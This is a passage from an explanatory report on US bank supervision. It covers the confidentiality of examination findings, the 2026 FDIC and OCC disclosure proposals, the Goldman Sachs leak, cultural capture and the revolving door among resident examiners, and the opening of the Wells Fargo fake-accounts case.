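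The comparison with JPMorgan Chase has a limit. Bernanke (2010), in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*, told Congress that the Federal Reserve "was not Lehman's supervisor". The Fed's two on-site examiners could collect information but had no power over Lehman's capital, risk management or disclosures, according to testimony reported by Peak Newsroom (2010). The SEC did oversee Lehman, so it has less excuse for not acting on what it knew about the firm's liquidity. A lack of power doesn't explain why either agency's monitors missed Repo 105, since finding it required only information.

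### Making it harder to withhold information

Supervisors can bypass the bank's summaries by taking raw data straight from its systems. A daily feed of trading positions would have shown the synthetic credit portfolio growing, and software can detect an interrupted feed more reliably than a busy examiner can spot a missing report. But a feed contains only what someone decided to include. A feed of trading positions would have carried the traders' own valuations, which the OCC would have needed to check against prices from elsewhere. Supervisors also need staff who can interpret the data. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General recommended assessing whether the New York Fed needed more people who understood market risk and modelling.

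Direct access to the bank's systems lets examiners look things up without asking, so managers have less opportunity to shape the answer. It helps most when an examiner already has a question. Examiners could have found the Repo 105 entries in Lehman's ledgers quickly if they had heard of the practice, but otherwise they would have had little reason to look among the many thousands of ordinary repos. The systems also don't record what traders intend to do next, or much of what managers explain in conversation.

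Unannounced requests help examiners catch a bank that improves its figures for a known date. Lehman's balance sheet shrank at the end of each quarter and grew again within days, so figures for a random mid-quarter date would have exposed the difference. But examiners who make unannounced requests lose the advantages of giving the bank early notice, and a bank determined to conceal something can still answer only the question it was asked.

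Penalties are meant to deter that kind of answer. Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison, and agencies can also punish the bank itself. In January 2013 the OCC ordered JPMorgan Chase to correct unsafe or unsound practices in its derivatives trading (OCC, 2013). That September the OCC fined the bank $300 million, the Federal Reserve and the SEC fined it $200 million each, and the British conduct regulator fined it £137.6 million, partly because the bank had not been open with its supervisor there. The US derivatives regulator fined it another $100 million in October. Shareholders bore both the trading loss and the fines, which totaled about $1 billion, roughly a sixth of the loss.

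Individuals are much harder to punish, because prosecutors have to prove what a person knew and intended. The US Justice Department charged two former JPMorgan Chase traders in 2013 with hiding losses, then dropped the case in 2017 after losing confidence in its main witness. The fines on JPMorgan Chase also did not stop Wells Fargo from later giving the OCC inaccurate statements about its sales practices. Heavier penalties might deter more lies, but they could also lead managers to clear every answer with a lawyer, and examiners depend on frank conversation to learn what to ask about.

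## Why are examination findings secret, and what does the secrecy cost?

Officials keep examination findings secret mainly so that bankers will talk freely to examiners. A bank's customers and shareholders cannot find out its supervisory rating, and a bank that announced its own rating, even a good one, would break federal rules. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also uses resident inspectors, publishes most of their reports on individual power stations.

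### What counts as confidential supervisory information

The agencies define confidential supervisory information (CSI) slightly differently. The Federal Reserve's regulation covers nonpublic information that the banking exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) protects from release. This includes whatever it creates or obtains while supervising, investigating or penalising a bank, and anything derived from that material. Examination reports, ratings and MRAs are all CSI, and so is the part of a bank's board minutes that describes an MRA. The FDIC calls its equivalent "confidential information", and the OCC's current rule uses a broader category, "non-public OCC information".

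A bank's ordinary business records do not become CSI just because an examiner has read them. In a proposal to rewrite its disclosure rules, the OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan, which is CSI in the OCC's files but not on the bank's own computers. It is less clear whether an internal memo is CSI when it discusses a compliance problem that examiners have also raised. In *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), Simpson Thacher doubts that the proposed wording settles such cases.

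Confidential supervisory information (CSI), such as an examination report, belongs to the agency even after the bank's directors receive a copy, and the agency decides who else may read it. The OCC now proposes to claim full ownership only of the information in its own possession. For the bank's copy, it would keep only the right to restrict disclosure, so the bank still could not publish the report.

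### The legal basis for secrecy

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 8 covers material "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports on financial institutions. Courts have read "related to" very broadly. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington let the OCC withhold reports on whether banks obeyed consumer lending law, even though releasing them was unlikely to cause a bank run. Congress narrowed the exemptions somewhat in 2016 by requiring agencies to foresee some harm from release before withholding a record. In 2024 the same court applied that test to a monitor's report on the bank HSBC, and sent the case back to the lower court because the government had not shown what specific harm release would cause.

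In lawsuits, disclosure is governed by the bank examination privilege, which judges developed separately from FOIA. The privilege protects examiners' opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material. Shareholders suing a bank might therefore obtain the loan figures examiners collected, but not the examiners' opinion of the managers who made the loans. A judge can set the privilege aside for good cause, after weighing how relevant the material is, whether the evidence exists elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government played in it, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future. Only the agency can waive the privilege, so a bank that wants to use a favourable report in its defence needs the agency's permission.

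Exemption 8 and the privilege only allow an agency to withhold its own records. The restrictions on banks come from the agencies' regulations in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (part 4 for the OCC, part 261 for the Federal Reserve and part 309 for the FDIC). Each part forbids a bank and its staff to disclose CSI without permission, with some exceptions. The FDIC has the strictest rule. Its *Disclosure of Information* (2026) requires a bank to get prior approval for almost any disclosure, apart from giving certain examination materials to its parent company.

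### What a bank with a poor rating may say

Suppose the OCC lowers a publicly traded national bank's rating from 2 to 4 and issues an MRA about its plans for a cash shortage. The bank's investors would want to know this. Bowman (2026), in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, notes that a rating can affect a bank's deposit insurance premiums, its cost of funding and its chances of getting applications approved.

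The bank is not allowed to tell investors about the rating or the MRA. Securities law can still require it to disclose the underlying weakness, such as a heavy reliance on large uninsured deposits, so its lawyers must describe the problem without revealing that examiners found it. If an analyst asks whether the bank has unresolved findings, managers must decline to answer. Managers of healthy banks must decline too, so investors can't infer from a refusal that a bank has unresolved findings.

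The bank may show the findings to its outside lawyers and auditors because the OCC's current rule has an exception for them. A bank supervised by the FDIC would have to ask the agency first.

The secrecy rules are most awkward when a bank is looking for a buyer. A potential buyer needs to know what the examiners found, because it will inherit the problems and have to fix them. The OCC's current rule has no general exception for merger talks, although the agency has often given permission to share the findings when a bank was in trouble. Without permission, a buyer may agree to a merger it would have refused had it seen the findings. The OCC acknowledges that buyers' strong need for the information tempts banks to get around the rules.

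### Does secrecy make bankers candid?

One argument for secrecy is that examiners need frank conversations with bankers. A manager would probably not admit to a doubt about a trading strategy if customers, competitors or opposing lawyers could later read the admission. Examiners might also soften their written criticism if they expected the public to read it. The appeals court in Washington reasoned similarly in 1992, when it described bank supervision as informal, more or less continuous and dependent on good communication.

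Secrecy plausibly makes banks more forthcoming, but nobody has tested this well. JPMorgan Chase had full confidentiality in 2012 and still withheld information about its derivatives losses, so secrecy is not enough to make a bank forthcoming. Banks might be even less forthcoming without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar banks under different disclosure rules, but Exemption 8 applies to all American banks.

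Secrecy also shields the examiners. If they overlook a danger, or bully a bank over something trivial, outsiders are unlikely to notice. Bowman, who thinks supervisors have often pressed banks too hard, warned that the restrictions can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors". People who think supervisors are too soft can't see the findings that an agency failed to enforce. The public occasionally learns more, as when the Federal Reserve published its records on Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed, or when Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner, released secret recordings of her colleagues. Inspectors general, GAO and congressional committees can see confidential records, but they usually investigate after a large loss. Routine supervision of banks that survive therefore gets almost no scrutiny, and judging supervisors mainly by the banks that failed will make them look worse than they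 are.

### Does secrecy prevent runs?

Courts have treated preventing bank runs as the main purpose of Exemption 8. A bank with a rating of 4 may have a year or more to recover if it can raise capital or sell a bad business. If its depositors learned the rating, they might withdraw their money at once and make recovery impossible. In June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer published a letter warning regulators that IndyMac, a California savings bank, might fail. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next two weeks, and regulators then closed the bank. Mortgage losses had already brought IndyMac close to collapse, so the letter probably only hastened its failure.

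Supervisors have also published bad news without causing a run. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve announced the results of stress tests on 19 large banking groups, naming 10 that needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. The results reassured investors, and most of the 10 raised the money privately. But the Treasury had promised in advance to provide any capital they could not raise. Depositors have less reason to withdraw their money when they learn of a weakness and a credible remedy together, and an ordinary rating comes with no promise of capital.

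Secrecy can cost investors money. Someone who buys a bank's shares the week before a formal order becomes public may be buying from someone who has guessed at problems the bank has known about for months. Lenders cannot charge a bank more for a weakness they don't know about, so its managers feel less pressure to fix it. Uninsured depositors, who bear part of the loss if the bank fails, can't demand a higher rate for it either. Secrecy is easiest to justify while the bank is correcting the problem, and harder when the bank makes no progress but keeps raising money from people who would want to know about it.

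### Does secrecy help examiners act early?

A confidential finding does little harm to the bank's reputation, so an examiner can issue one based on judgement, before the evidence would satisfy a court. If every matter requiring attention (MRA) were public, banks would contest more of them and agencies would wait for a stronger case, by which time the bank might already have lost money.

The same freedom lets an agency make policy one bank at a time. If examiners tell 20 banks in confidence to avoid a line of business, they have come close to writing a rule without the public notice and comment a rule requires. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent letters to more than 20 banks asking them to pause, or not to expand, crypto-related activities. The public could read most of the text only after a firm working for Coinbase, a crypto exchange, sued for the letters under FOIA. The FDIC may have had good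 reasons for caution, since several crypto firms collapsed in 2022, but other banks, Congress and the crypto firms could not argue against a policy they had not seen.

Agencies could publish the substance of their findings without naming the banks. That would reveal policy that is now hidden, with little risk of causing a run. It would work well for the thousands of community banks but less well for the eight firms in the Federal Reserve's top programme, because a reader who knows the industry could often guess which of them had the problem. The Federal Reserve currently publishes totals of findings, and in December 2025 it released the manual that its staff use to supervise those eight firms, which shows the procedures but not how examiners apply them to any bank.

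### The leak to Goldman Sachs

In the best known breach of CSI rules, confidential documents went to the investment bank Goldman Sachs, but they did not reach the public or cause a run. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed after seven years and joined Goldman in July 2014. Goldman advised smaller banks, and it assigned Bansal to a client he had helped to supervise. Jason Gross, a friend still at the New York Fed, sent him the documents, which Bansal shared with colleagues. Goldman discovered this in September, reported it to the authorities, and dismissed Bansal and his supervisor. The New York Fed dismissed Gross.

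Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property and received probation and small fines. The Federal Reserve also barred Bansal from banking. New York State's financial regulator fined Goldman $50 million in 2015, and the Federal Reserve fined it $36.3 million in 2016. Together, the two fines came to about one day's revenue for the firm. The Federal Reserve found that the problem went beyond one employee, and that since at least 2012 Goldman's staff had used CSI in presentations to win business from clients.

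The leak weakens the claim that secrecy protects banks equally. The documents were useful to Goldman because its competitors could not get them. Former examiners are well placed to obtain or remember such material.

A similar case might be harder to prosecute today. The theft statute, section 641 of the federal criminal code, applies to property and things of value, and courts have become reluctant to count regulatory information as either. In 2022 an appeals court overturned convictions over leaked plans for Medicare payments to doctors and hospitals. The US Justice Department had by then conceded that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value in the government's own hands, which would be hard to show for an examination report.

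### The proposals of 2026

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board approved a proposal to loosen its disclosure rules, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The OCC followed with its own proposal on August 3. Both would let banks share confidential supervisory information with certain recipients without prior approval. The sharing would have to be necessary or appropriate for the bank's business under the FDIC's proposal, and for effective supervision under the OCC's. The OCC interprets that phrase generously, so its test is less strict than it sounds.

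| Recipient | FDIC's proposal | OCC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates, such as a parent company | Yes | Yes |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement | Yes, on the same terms as other service providers |
| Other service providers | Yes, with an agreement | US firms only, with an agreement and a log of what the bank shares |
| Majority shareholder | Yes, with an agreement | Under consideration |
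| Future senior executives | After a job offer, with an agreement | During interviews, one candidate at a time, with the board's approval and an agreement |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three banks in five years, with an agreement; no limit once the bank has signed a merger deal | Up to three per transaction, during good-faith talks, with an agreement |
| Nonprofit groups | Under consideration | Yes, with an agreement, to compile anonymous data or represent banks' interests |

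The OCC's proposal could make sharing harder in one respect, because service providers would have to accept the OCC's authority over their work as if the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors, some of whom can see CSI today without accepting that condition.

The nonprofit exception could allow outsiders to study supervision for the first time, since a university could collect findings from many banks and publish the totals. But the banks would choose whether to share their records and with whom. Trade associations are likely to use the exception most, and they have more reason to document harsh supervision than lax supervision.

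*OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) quotes Comptroller Jonathan Gould calling the public's understanding of supervision "essential" when he announced the proposal. Yet the public would gain little direct access to CSI until it was 25 years old. After that, the OCC would release records on request unless an exemption applied and it had good cause to refuse. The FDIC would instead let banks disclose records of that age, subject to privacy and trade secret laws. The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved will have left and the findings will reveal little about the bank's current condition, but both are true well before then. Under this limit, the OCC's 2012 records on JPMorgan Chase's derivatives losses would stay closed until 2037.

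The OCC would also delete the reference in its rule to criminal penalties under section 641, partly because of the recent court decisions and partly because it believes the threat discourages lawful disclosure. It could still impose civil penalties and refer an extraordinary case to the Justice Department. The FDIC has proposed no similar change (Morrison Foerster, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, 2026).

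Comments on both proposals closed on October 5, after the FDIC extended its deadline by five weeks. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December, so the existing restrictions still apply. State regulators have asked the FDIC for changes. Their association, the CSBS, worries that a state-chartered bank could mistake a state agency's confidential records for the FDIC's and share them.

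The Federal Reserve has moved more slowly, perhaps because it loosened its rule in 2020 and already lets banks share CSI with affiliates and outside lawyers. In January 2026 Bowman announced a review of what should count as CSI. She complained that fear of criminal penalties kept banks from warning one another about fraud and cyberattacks. In August Simpson Thacher still described a Federal Reserve proposal as only a possibility, and the Federal Reserve seems not to have issued one since.

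### Keeping sensitive records at the bank

All three agencies were trying to reduce how much information they held, while two of them were preparing to let banks share more. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had got into its email system and read highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. JPMorgan Chase and some other banks then sent the agency less information electronically. This supports part of the argument from candour, since banks shared less when they doubted that the government could protect their data. It does not show that they would hide weaknesses from an agency that chose to publish its findings.

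On July 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued a joint statement on highly sensitive information. Bank managers will identify material they think needs special handling, and the agencies will decide whether extra precautions are justified. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of 'highly sensitive' exam materials* (2026) lists examples such as network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the bank's systems. As a precaution, examiners may read such material at the bank instead of copying it to the agency's systems. The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about any confirmed or potential material breach involving confidential supervisory information (CSI) within 72 hours of discovering it, unless legal restrictions prevent this (FDIC (2026)).

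The statement does not let a bank refuse a request, and the agencies insist on access throughout an examination. It gives examiners a new reason to work on site, at a time when remote access had been making their desks inside the bank less necessary. But when an examiner reads a document at the bank without copying it, colleagues at the agency cannot easily check the examiner's conclusion against it. If the bank later fails, investigators may also find it harder to establish what the examiner saw.

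## Do resident examiners come to see the bank as its managers do?

Some resident examiners have, according to people who worked beside them, but nobody has measured how many or how much it changes their decisions. An examiner who spends years reading a bank's reports and talking to the people who wrote them may come to share their opinion of which risks matter. Wider access to the bank would not correct this, because the examiner would interpret the extra documents the same way.

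Economists first attributed regulatory capture to material interest, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank in the hope of a job there, or an agency goes easy on the firms whose fees fund it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, names the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished, as perhaps the worst offender before the 2008 crisis. The agency depended on fees from the savings banks it supervised and seemed to court them by promising lax treatment. It let IndyMac, which failed in July 2008, backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked stronger and avoided FDIC restrictions.

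James Kwak, a law professor, thinks an industry can get much the same result from officials who want nothing from it as from those who hope to gain from it. He calls this cultural capture. The officials sincerely believe they are serving the public, but their idea of what the public needs comes partly from the industry.

### Identity, status and relationships

People trust members of their own group more than outsiders, even when the group is new and randomly assigned. In one study that Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoons more than members of other platoons. A resident examiner belongs to an agency but spends the working day among bankers. In 2010, staff who were setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new federal agency, visited a large financial institution. One of the institution's executives introduced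 himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the institution's existing supervisor. The examiner may have meant only that they shared a building, but the remark could also suggest that the examiner identified with the institution.

People also defer to those of higher status, even when the status is irrelevant. In one experiment, players made more generous offers to "stars" who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz. Bankers earn far more than examiners, and before the crisis finance also had great intellectual prestige. When banks wanted to use value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, some regulators could not follow the mathematics. They had to choose between a crude old rule, which treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, and an untested method that famous economists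 supported. Kwak suspects that prestige helped persuade regulators to accept the models. JPMorgan Chase's London traders later showed how much a change of model could make the figures look better.

Personal relationships can also influence examiners, since most people dislike upsetting someone they will have to face again. Steve Randy Waldman, one of the financial bloggers the Treasury invited to meet its officials in 2009, wrote that he had come away more sympathetic and so had been "corrupted, a little", although the Treasury had given him nothing except cookies. A resident examiner who tells a bank's chief risk officer that her department is weak still has to meet her every week and depends on her for information.

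Kwak wrote mainly about officials who make rules, and most of his experiments involved small sums and people with no professional duty to be sceptical. Resident examiners have much more contact with bankers than rule-makers do, which should make the effect stronger, but they also have training in resisting it. The OCC, for instance, offers some staff a course on handling confrontational bankers and delivering unwelcome conclusions. The theory gives good reason to look for cultural capture among resident examiners, but it can't establish how much there is.

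### What would distinguish capture from other explanations

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that he cannot isolate the effect of cultural capture. A regulatory decision usually has several sufficient causes, and nobody collects data on social ties such as whether regulators' and bankers' children go to school together. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he recalled that he had found it hardest to separate cultural capture from ideology. A regulator who believes that markets discipline banks may have learned this from bankers, a university course or the president who appointed the head of the agency.

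Bank supervision offers better evidence on this question than rule-making does, because many examiners apply the same standards to different banks and record their judgements in writing. Rival explanations for a lenient decision predict different patterns in those records.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Lack of information | Examiners did not have the important facts when they decided |
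| Lack of power | Examiners wanted to act but concluded that they had no authority |
| Official policy | Examiners were lenient at every bank, and changed when the agency's leaders did |
| Material interest | Examiners were most lenient toward banks that later hired them |
| Cultural capture | With the same facts, powers and instructions, examiners grew more lenient the longer they stayed at a bank |

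Examiners who have known a bank for years may be lenient because they have learned which of its weaknesses are harmless, rather than because they have adopted its managers' views. An agency could test this by giving the same evidence to examiners who had never met the managers, and later comparing both groups' judgements with the bank's actual losses. If the resident examiners predicted the losses less accurately, familiarity had misled them. No agency appears to have published such a test. Economists have studied whether banks far from their supervisor's office take more risk, but distance affects what examiners know about a bank as well as how they feel about its managers.

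The OCC failed to follow up on its 2010 finding against JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office. By these standards, overwork could explain that failure, but a lack of information or power cannot.

### What David Beim heard at the New York Fed

The best direct evidence comes from people inside the New York Fed. Beim (2014) told a Senate committee that its president, William Dudley, asked him for a study of systemic risk in late spring 2009. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School and a former banker, had recommended to the New York Fed in 1997 that examiners monitor banks continuously and learn more about how they made their money.

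Beim and his team interviewed the New York Fed's own staff about what had gone wrong before the crisis. According to ProPublica's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the report was meant to stay internal, and Beim could ask anyone anything. Staff told the team that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following up. One supervisor recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, but he kept it in a footnote.

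Much of the report concerns deference to superiors instead. Managers at the New York Fed decided by consensus, and successive layers of review weakened examiners' findings. Staff learned to find out what their boss thought before giving an opinion, and they worried about the consequences of even small mistakes. These habits could make an agency lenient even if its examiners had no sympathy for bankers. Moving examiners out of the bank would not end the habits, because the superiors they feared worked at the New York Fed.

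Beim's evidence is limited because he spoke to people who were looking back on a disaster and had reasons to blame the institution or one another, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. A later, independent investigation by the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2016) supports the complaint about speaking up. It found that supervision staff at the Reserve Banks kept their views to themselves for reasons that included fear of retaliation in performance reviews, a belief that nothing would change, and an expectation that employees be completely sure before they spoke.

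### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

After the crisis the New York Fed recruited more outside experts, partly on Beim's advice that it needed people who would speak up. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, who joined in October 2011 and worked with the team inside Goldman Sachs. By her account, a Goldman executive said at an early meeting that some consumer protection laws did not apply to sufficiently wealthy clients, and a New York Fed colleague told her afterwards that she hadn't heard it. She then taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of the recordings in September 2014.

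In January 2012 the New York Fed's team was discussing a deal between Goldman and Santander, a Spanish bank that had to meet a new European capital requirement by the middle of the year. Goldman would temporarily hold some of the shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a fee, which would improve Santander's capital ratio. Michael Silva, who led the team, told his colleagues that the deal seemed legal but amounted to window dressing. Its early terms had also called for the New York Fed to state that it had no objection, but the New York Fed had not done so. An examiner raised this only briefly and tentatively at a meeting with Goldman, and the deal went ahead. After the meeting, one member of the team worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

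This episode is weak evidence of capture, though it is often cited as proof. The examiners had spotted the deal and disliked it but doubted they could stop it, so a lack of power explains much of what they did. The timid question is stronger evidence, but examiners who depend on a bank's candour also have a rational motive to be polite, and the same motive underlies the official case for keeping their findings secret.

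Segarra's dispute was about conflicts of interest, which a bank has when it could profit at the expense of a client it advises. Goldman had recently advised El Paso, an energy company, on its sale to Kinder Morgan, in which Goldman owned a large stake. The Federal Reserve had issued guidance that large firms should manage such risks across the whole firm. Segarra reviewed the material Goldman gave her and concluded that Goldman had no policy that met the guidance. She said the specialists covering the subject at other banks agreed. Silva disagreed, citing a section on conflicts in Goldman's published code of conduct, and he and his deputy pressed her to change her conclusion. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months in the job.

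Segarra sued in October 2013, claiming that the New York Fed had dismissed her for refusing to alter her findings. A federal judge threw out the case in April 2014. The law she relied on protects employees who report violations of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the Federal Reserve's guidance was only advisory. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2015. Neither court had to decide whether she was right about Goldman. The New York Fed rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed her for poor performance.

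The dispute looks more like cultural capture than the Santander deal does. Everyone on the team had access to the same documents, the New York Fed clearly had the power to issue a finding, and the newcomer judged the bank more harshly than the people who knew it well. But the same dispute could have arisen if a new examiner read the guidance too strictly and more experienced colleagues corrected her. The public has heard only extracts from recordings that one side made, which is too little to choose between these accounts. The recordings are better evidence of how examiners spoke to bankers. They show examiners going into meetings with strong doubts and expressing them so gently that a banker could easily have missed them.

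### The revolving door

Some examiners leave to work for banks. GAO, in *OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* (2019), counted 610 people who left the OCC between 2015 and 2017 for reasons other than retirement. Of these, 86 filled in the form required of anyone leaving for a bank, savings association or holding company. Of those 86, 27 had found the job through an online search, and the other 59 had heard about it through personal connections or from the bank's officials, sometimes its chief executive.

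Federal law limits such moves for some examiners. A senior examiner who led work at a bank for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency may not take pay from that bank for a year after leaving. If other examiners join a bank they recently examined, a colleague who covers a different bank is supposed to check their work for undue leniency. The OCC carried out 16 of these checks in the three years, and one led to a referral to the Treasury's inspector general. GAO found three more departures that seemed to need a check but did not get one. The FDIC knew even less about where its staff went. In 2020 GAO found that it had no process for collecting this information, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020).

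The numbers show that examiners could trade leniency for a job, but not that they do. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi looked for signs of such a trade in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They used publicly posted CVs to trace the careers of a large sample of federal and state bank regulators, then compared job moves in each state with the number of enforcement actions there. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs.

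Lucca and his co-authors prefer an explanation they call regulatory schooling. Banks want people who understand the rules and how supervisors apply them, and this knowledge is most valuable when supervisors are strict. An ambitious examiner therefore has a reason to be demanding, or at least to become expert in complicated requirements. This is a different conflict of interest, because it rewards complexity whether or not it makes banks safer. Their study also found that more regulators left during booms and that the better educated ones tended to leave sooner. Agencies therefore lose skilled people while banks are taking on the risks that cause the next crisis, which is a serious problem even if those who leave are honest.

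In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied American financial firms that hired people from their regulators. Measures of a firm's risk fell on average in the quarter after the hire. A firm that hired someone to gain protection from its regulator would be more likely to take more risk afterward. The fall is consistent with banks hiring former examiners to improve their risk management, though a bank that had already decided to become more cautious might also make such a hire.

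Both studies are evidence against the simplest theory of capture, in which banks reward favours with jobs. Neither rules out individual deals, which averages can hide, and neither isolates resident examiners. They also provide little evidence about cultural capture, which affects even people who never leave. Kwak worries that the revolving door makes examiners and bankers feel like the same people at different stages of a career, a feeling that would not show up on a CV.

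### Moving examiners out, or around

Kwak accepts that the relationships behind cultural capture also help regulators get information and cooperation, so most ways of weakening those relationships leave the agency knowing less about the bank.

A panel of foreign supervisors advising the OCC warned in *An International Review of OCC's Supervision of Large and Midsize Institutions* (2013) that resident examiners could become stale and too familiar with a bank's middle managers. The panel wanted to move them into shared OCC offices, where it also expected them to compare their banks more often. It interviewed people at the OCC, another agency and two large banks over about nine days. It did not test whether resident examiners were more lenient than others, so its advice rests on the members' experience.

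The OCC would lose more knowledge by moving its examiners out of banks in some cities than in others. In New York, an examiner in a shared office could still reach several banks easily. Jonathan Fiechter, who led the panel, admitted to American Banker that some cities have one large national bank and few others, so examiners would have to fly in regularly. Those examiners would keep their access to documents but lose unplanned conversations, and would probably put off small questions until the next trip.

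The OCC accepted much of the advice in 2014 but never completed the relocation. In December 2017 Joseph Otting, a former banker in his second week as Comptroller, cancelled it as "not practical". American Banker reported that the move would have affected hundreds of examiners. PYMNTS's *Otting Reverses Policy And Lets Bank Examiners Stay* gave the cost of separate offices as the reason. Otting also said that rotation and other reforms already guarded against capture. BloombergQuint's *Trump Watchdog's Reversal on Bank Oversight Ripped by Democrats* reported that Senate Democrats, including Sherrod Brown and Elizabeth Warren, objected that examiners who stayed would be more likely to sympathise with the executives they policed. GAO found that the OCC's risk management office had not formally analysed the decision.

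The OCC's rotation policy let many staff stay at the same bank. The agency had promised to move large-bank examiners every five years, but only in cities with several large banks. By 2018 the five-year limit applied to examiners-in-charge. The leaders of the smaller groups within each team had to change position only every ten years, and could do so without leaving the bank. Someone could lead the work on credit risk for ten years and then on asset management for another ten without breaking the policy. Most of the staff had no duty to rotate, because the policy covered only the managers who made daily supervisory decisions, about 23 percent of the large-bank division. The others worked under a union agreement that had no rotation requirement.

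An agency loses less knowledge if it rotates only the leader, since the rest of the team remembers the bank's history. But the panel was most worried about the examiners who deal with middle managers, and they are the ones who stay. Rotating everyone at once would address that worry, but the new team would have to rely on the bank to explain itself. Staggered moves are a reasonable compromise if departing examiners leave good notes.

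The OCC, which had about 620 large-bank examiners at the time, planned to expand its central pool of risk specialists from 21 to 100, according to Compliance Week. By July 2018, about 17 percent of the large-bank staff were not dedicated to one bank. A specialist who sees the same kind of loan at ten banks can tell when one bank is unusually lax, and does not need to stay on good terms with its managers. But the specialist will know less about that bank's history and systems, and may depend on the resident team to mention anything odd. Kwak suggests that agencies appoint internal devil's advocates, but they would have the same difficulty because they can argue only from the facts the team gives them.

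### Keeping a record of how decisions change

GAO concentrated on documentation as a safeguard. An agency can't tell whether a bank's influence changed a decision if its files contain only the final version. In two of the three large-bank examinations whose papers GAO reviewed, examiners had proposed matters requiring attention (MRAs) that did not appear in the letter to the bank, and the files did not explain how the team had decided to drop them. The final letter in one examination was the ninth draft, and the OCC had deleted the other eight, as its policy required.

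Bankers had several chances to influence a finding before it became final. GAO interviewed 69 OCC staff who supervised large banks. Of these, 33 said that their teams met informally with the bank before the official exit meeting, and six said that these meetings could change their findings. Staff also described bankers who bypassed the team and went to senior OCC officials, some of whom dealt with the bank themselves and did not necessarily tell the examiners. These contacts are not improper in themselves, since a bank may have good reason to dispute a finding. But some bankers earned bonuses for avoiding findings, and the OCC did not require anyone to record what the bankers said.

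The OCC counted regulatory capture among its risks but assessed it only by the tone of its press coverage and compliance with the rotation policy. Neither measure could reveal a team that had become too lenient, because journalists do not see examiners' findings and an examiner can defer to the bank for five years and still rotate on time.

The OCC objected that keeping minutes and drafts would take time away from supervision. It would, but unlike most of the other remedies, these records add to the agency's knowledge of the bank. A new examiner-in-charge could learn from them why predecessors had not pursued a problem. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations in 2019 and later carried out most of them in some form. Since 2022 its examiners have had to record why a proposed MRA was not issued to the bank.

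In June 2026 GAO still listed two recommendations as open. One was to check for conflicts of interest when assigning staff to a bank, which the Federal Reserve's scheduling software already did. The other was to track examiners' informal recommendations, which they may give orally and which banks are free to ignore. The OCC forbids examiners to use these as a milder substitute for an MRA, but without a central record it cannot easily tell whether they do. This may matter more now that the OCC has narrowed the grounds for MRAs, because examiners will have to express more of their concerns in forms that do not bind the bank.

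## What did the examiners at Wells Fargo know, and when did they act?

By January 2010 the OCC's examiners at Wells Fargo knew that employees had reported about 700 cases of cheating on sales targets. They did not examine how the bank controlled its sales until 2015, and the OCC did not fine the bank until September 2016. Unlike the examiners at JPMorgan Chase, who had overlooked warnings in the risk reports they received, those at Wells Fargo read the important figures, asked a senior executive about them and accepted her answer.

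### The fake accounts

Wells Fargo wanted every household it served to have eight of its products, such as a savings account, a credit card and a mortgage. Executives promoted the goal as "Going for Gr-Eight", and in the second quarter of 2010 the average reached a record 6.06 products per household. Branch employees had sales quotas and could lose their jobs for missing them. Some opened accounts without telling the customer, forged signatures or ordered credit cards customers hadn't requested. They also moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts to make it look as if the customers had paid into them, a practice called simulated funding.

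Nobody knows how many such accounts there were. Fortune's *Even the Watchdog Overseeing Wells Fargo Blew It* (2017) gave a figure of up to 2 million, and Banking Dive later gave roughly 3.5 million. Lawyers for former executives dispute how regulators made these estimates, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. It is more certain that the bank fired 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years. Claudia Russ Anderson, a former executive, argues that this was not many for a bank with 6,000 branches. But the figure includes only the people the bank caught, and executives had taken steps that kept it down.

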